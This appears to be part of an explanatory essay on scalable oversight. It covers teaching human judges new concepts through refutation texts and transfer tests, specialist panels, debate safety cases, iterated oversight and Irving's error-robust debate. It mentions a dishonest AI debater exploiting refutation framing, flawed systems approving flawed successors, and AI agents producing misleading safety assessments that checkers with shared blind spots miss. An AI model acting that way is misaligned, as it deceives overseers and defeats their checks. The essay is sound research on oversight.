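Better teaching would raise *p*. One well-studied method is the refutation text, which names a misconception and corrects it, as Muller's refutation video did. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 294 results from 71 articles that compared such texts with other texts. Readers of refutation texts scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on average for the accuracy of their beliefs afterwards, which would put the average reader at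 about the 64th percentile of those who read the other texts. For physics, the estimated difference was 0.54 standard deviations.

An earlier analysis, Schroeder and Kucera's *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (2022), found a similar average but gives more reason for caution. The advantage was 0.41 standard deviations across 44 comparisons with 3,869 people, but it fell to 0.28 after adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished. In dissertations, which universities accept whatever the results, it was only 0.11. Danielson and colleagues found a smaller difference between published and unpublished work (0.39 and 0.31), so the benefit is probably real but modest.

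The effect of refutation texts is also unpredictable. Danielson and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26. They examined 26 features of the texts, readers and experiments, including the readers' age and the delay before the test, and none explained the variation. A developer who wants to teach judges about entropy therefore can't tell beforehand whether a refutation text will help a lot or do nothing.

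These texts may work because the reader has the old and new ideas in mind at once and notices that they conflict. The old idea stays in memory, but the new one becomes more likely to come to mind later. This fits the evidence that scientific ideas coexist with intuitive ones instead of erasing them. It also means that the writer has to know which old idea to mention, and nobody knows that for a concept a machine has just formed.

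Danielson and colleagues warn that correcting a misconception is not the same as conceptual change. Someone can learn that COVID-19 vaccines do not cause infertility without understanding any more about viruses or fertility. However, they left out studies with interactive teaching, so a judge who can ask questions might gain more.

A dishonest debater can use the same format effectively for a false explanation, opening with "Many people think the water level stays the same, but this is a mistake." The experiments tested texts that refuted real misconceptions, so they don't show whether a judge would notice when a text rejects a correct belief instead.

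### Mistakes that people are sure of

Judges who are sure of a wrong idea may be easier to correct than judges who are less sure. In experiments with general-knowledge questions, people corrected wrong answers more often if they had been confident in them, provided that they saw the right answer straight away. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect and think that the surprise of being wrong makes people pay more attention to the correction.

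In *Refutations in science texts lead to hypercorrection of misconceptions*, Van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues (2015) tested whether the effect also occurs with explanations. They asked 114 Dutch eighth-graders whether 16 statements were true, such as "The brightest stars are the largest stars", and how sure they were. The pupils then read a passage of roughly 110 to 125 words on each topic. Half read passages that explicitly refuted the misconception, and half read ordinary ones.

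A week later, pupils who had read refutations correctly answered 88 percent of the true-or-false questions they had confidently got wrong, compared with 64 percent for pupils who had read ordinary passages. For mistakes made with little confidence, both groups reached 92 percent. So the refutations helped with confident mistakes, but these were still harder to correct than the others. Despite the paper's title, this is the opposite of the original hypercorrection effect, as van Loon and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the pupils may have been less surprised because the correction came later, inside a passage, rather than directly after their answer. If that is the reason, an overseer should ask judges to commit to a prediction and then tell them immediately if it is wrong.

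When the pupils had to answer in their own words, refutations made no reliable difference. The pupils gave the right explanation for 58 percent of their earlier confident mistakes after refutations and 48 percent after ordinary passages. Rejecting a wrong idea is easier than explaining the right one, and a judge choosing between two debaters may sometimes need only to do the former. On a new problem, that is unlikely to be enough.

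The refutations did not improve the pupils' judgement of their own learning. The pupils expected to answer about 54 percent of the questions correctly on topics they later got wrong on the true-or-false test, and not much more, 60 percent, on the other topics. When they could choose passages to reread, they picked only about a third of those they still needed.

Corrections can also wear off. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) describes an experiment in which people answered science questions, saw the correct answers, and then answered the questions again either immediately or a week later. Butler, one of the researchers, suggested that practice in recalling the right answer might keep the old one from coming back (Duke Today, 2012). A judge who rules every week needs this practice more than one who rules once, an hour after the lesson.

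### Does a task after the lesson help?

Since people judge their own understanding so poorly, an overseer could make judges use a concept before they rule. *Learning science and the illusion of understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2026) tested this in two experiments with students training to be primary school teachers in Germany. All watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video explaining that energy changes form, moves from place to place, becomes less useful and is never created or destroyed.

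In the first experiment, 88 students then spent up to half an hour applying these ideas to a car driving uphill and to a wind turbine that powers a lamp. Another 96 students had no task. Both groups rated how well they understood the topic and answered 20 questions that did not reuse the video's examples.

The task made students less sure of themselves. Their average rating fell from 3.60 to 3.30 on a five-point scale, while students without a task gave 3.59. But the task did not measurably improve their learning, as the two groups answered 49 and 50 percent of the test questions correctly. One reason may be that students received no feedback between uploading their answers and starting the next questionnaire. At Ohio State, scores rose when students found out immediately whether their homework answers were right.

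Lower confidence helps an overseer only if the people who lose confidence were overconfident. The correlation between students' ratings and their test scores was 0.21 without the task and 0.36 with it, so the ratings may have become more accurate. But with groups of this size, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Among the lower-scoring half of students, who most resemble laypeople facing a concept gap, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer found no significant correlation with or without the task.

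The second experiment added a group that only had to repeat and explain what the video had said. This group's ratings fell less than those of students who applied the ideas to new examples. About a month later, the correlation between ratings and scores was 0.50 among students who had done either task and 0.03 among those who had only watched the video.

The evidence for this large, lasting benefit is weak. It rests on 31 students with a task and 17 without, fewer than half of the 101 who had watched the video, and even a gap of this size could be due to chance in such small groups. The groups also differed before the video, when students without a task answered 29 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 41 and 44 percent in the other groups. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's discussion treats the group without a task as the one that knew more, which contradicts their figures. After a month,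 that group also had the lowest confidence of the three, so its members were hardly under an illusion of understanding. The first experiment is better evidence, and it mainly supports the claim that a demanding task lowers confidence.

### Counting only the judges who pass

Instead of relying on judges' ratings, an overseer could give judges a transfer test after the lesson and count only the verdicts of those who pass. Suppose 33 of 100 judges understand all the concepts they need, as in the opening calculation. If 90 percent of them pass the test and 10 percent of the others do, about 30 judges who understand the concepts will pass, along with 7 who don't. Judges who understand would then make up about 81 percent of those counted, up from 33 percent, but the overseer would discard nearly two-thirds of the verdicts.

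The test should include cases where the concept does not apply. Students at Ohio State who had learned the rule for magnetic forces also used it for electric forces, but they would have passed a test with only magnetic questions.

Judges who fail could also be taught again and retested until they pass, however long that takes. Teachers call this mastery learning. *Differentiated Instruction in Secondary Education*, a review of research on adapting lessons to students, reports very large gains of about 1.3 standard deviations in physics and 1.5 in mathematics from two studies in African schools. Each study covered only four schools, so differences between schools could explain much of these gains. Mastery learning also can't guarantee that judges will learn quickly, because some will need many rounds.

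The main objection is that if no human yet holds a concept, the only way to test whether a judge has learned it may be to use the AI system whose argument the judge is supposed to evaluate. The chess grandmasters were tested this way, since their answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's moves.

Where a concept makes predictions, people can get around part of the problem by testing judges on them. The AI system may write the questions, but the answers come from an experiment, a computation or a finished game. A judge who has learned something real should predict those results better than before, and better than people who had a different lesson. In chess, for example, one could play on from a position and see who wins. Nobody has to understand the concept in advance, but the results must arrive soon enough and not depend on the system's word. Many important questions, such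 as whether a new AI system will behave safely years from now, have no such results. A concept could also predict well in every case that people can test and still mislead them in the disputed one.

### Specialist judges

Choosing judges who already know the field reduces the number of concepts to teach. In the table above, a judge has a 6 percent chance of holding five new concepts after an hour of teaching. A specialist who already holds three of them has two to learn, which raises the chance to 77 percent.

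*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* suggests that this head start matters more than being a fast learner. It analyses more than 612,000 student interactions with online chemistry lessons at two-year colleges. Students with weaker preparation in mathematics knew less at the start, but they learned at nearly the same rate as the others. If judges are similar, a layperson is unlikely to catch up with a specialist during the same lesson, and picking quick learners will help less than picking people who already know something about the subject.

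Specialists are scarce and expensive, though, and training an AI system can take a very large number of verdicts. One way to need fewer verdicts from specialists is to train a second AI model to imitate them. That model then has to imitate them accurately, including on questions unlike those the specialists answered.

Specialists may also make the same mistakes, having learned from the same textbooks and teachers. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* judges is only as precise as the average of

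*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 5.3 independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1.8. Laypeople share misconceptions too, so a panel of specialists need not be worse in this respect, but nobody seems to have measured how alike specialists' errors are when they judge AI systems. UK AISI treats much of the design of such panels as open, including how much weight to give better-calibrated judges and whether extra time for each verdict is worth having fewer verdicts.

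Part of the specialists' advantage will also shrink as models catch up with what specialists know, as Recchia and colleagues warn of human evaluators in general. Specialists would still be able to follow an argument that uses their field's existing concepts. They would have to learn any concept that a machine invented, though they would be better prepared to do so than laypeople.

### An assumption about human input

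Some proposals for debate state how much they need from judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. The system is a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person about one to three weeks. Training by debate is supposed to make the agent honest enough that its remaining errors can't cause a disaster.

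The argument depends on what Buhl and colleagues call good human input, which they expect to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. Human judges, or a model that imitates them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that actually come up in debates. The danger is systematic error. Researchers could compare judges' verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but good results there might not carry over to questions without known answers. No one knows how small the systematic error would have to be.

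Their suggested improvements include better tools, the right number and type of judges, and a rule that lets debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater might block any claim about "displacement" and force the opponent to argue without the word. Using the rule would be easier than teaching judges the concept, but it would work only where researchers already know which claims people misjudge.

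Buhl and colleagues also make the judges' work easier by restricting the system to technical questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements. Even so, they do not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for safety on this basis.

### Taking smaller steps

Developers could have people check a system slightly more capable than they are, then use that system to help people oversee the next one, as Shah suggested in his exchange with bhauth. After a few steps, nobody would need to learn the newest concept in ten minutes, because a trusted system would already understand it and could check how others use it.

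The judge's trust then depends on every earlier check. If each step has a 5 percent chance of approving a system with a serious flaw, and the steps are independent, the chance that ten steps all go well is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Later checks might catch an earlier mistake, which would make the method safer than this. But a flawed system could also approve flawed successors.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues raise a related problem in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which examines plans to have AI agents do AI safety research. They argue that such agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. Training removes the mistakes that human reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. The agents' mistakes may also be unlike human ones, and some of their solutions may rest on arguments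 that people can't evaluate.

AI checkers don't necessarily solve this, because systems with the same training data or the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are likely to share blind spots. Suppose each of three checkers has a 10 percent chance of missing a flaw. All three will miss it once in 1,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they always miss the same flaws. An overseer who sees three approvals can't easily tell how independent the checkers are. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods such as debate will work for this kind of research, because those methods have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

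### Leaving some questions unanswered

Another way to ask less of people is to let the procedure return no answer when their judgement is unreliable. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts from the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, although nobody knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may overrule the judge's answer on any question he chooses, provided that his choices cover no more than *ε* of all questions:

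Pr(Bob rejects *x*) ≤ *ε*,

where *x* is a question drawn at random from some agreed collection. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size.

Suppose one question in 1,000 involves floating objects, and *ε* is also one in 1,000. Bob can then overrule every answer that depends on the judge's ideas about floating. This defeats false arguments that exploit those ideas, but also correct arguments that rely on them, so Alice needs other evidence, perhaps the weight of the water that spills from a full jug.

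Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, pointed out the danger in a comment on Irving's proposal. The questions relevant to a narrow question may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could reject all of them and Alice could never win. His example was a debate about whether one particular computer program ever stops. Specialised science has the same structure, which suggests that the procedure might give no answer to many of the questions people most want help with.

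The choice of the collection of questions matters as much. People may be right about 99.9 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters ask unusual ones, and a debate about an iceberg could consist entirely of questions from the remaining 0.1 percent. Irving notes that researchers can observe which questions debaters ask, but that people's reliability on them is still an assumption.

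Dai also asked how anyone could determine *ε* without correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers, and comparing those with ordinary verdicts would give some information about *ε*. Otherwise, developers could raise *ε* until the method stops being useful, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this isn't a great option, since it bases the limit on practicality rather than safety.

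In their discussion of the safety case, Irving defended the general idea by comparing it to Newton's physics. Suppose people know only Newton's theory, while an AI system has discovered relativity. Newton's formula for the energy of motion is accurate to within a hundredth of a percent at 1 percent of the speed of light, but at 90 percent it gives less than a third of the true value. A judge who has never heard of relativity can know the speeds at which people have tested the formula. Debaters could show that a question lies outside the tested range, which is much easier than teaching the judge relativity.

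Dai objected that people can see that a theory fails on some questions without being able to say exactly where it holds, and that an adversary could exploit the uncertain cases. Irving accepted that the approach has a drawback even when it works, because the AI systems would know the better theory but people could not use it. If success required that theory, for example in a contest between rival AI systems, declining to answer would not be enough.
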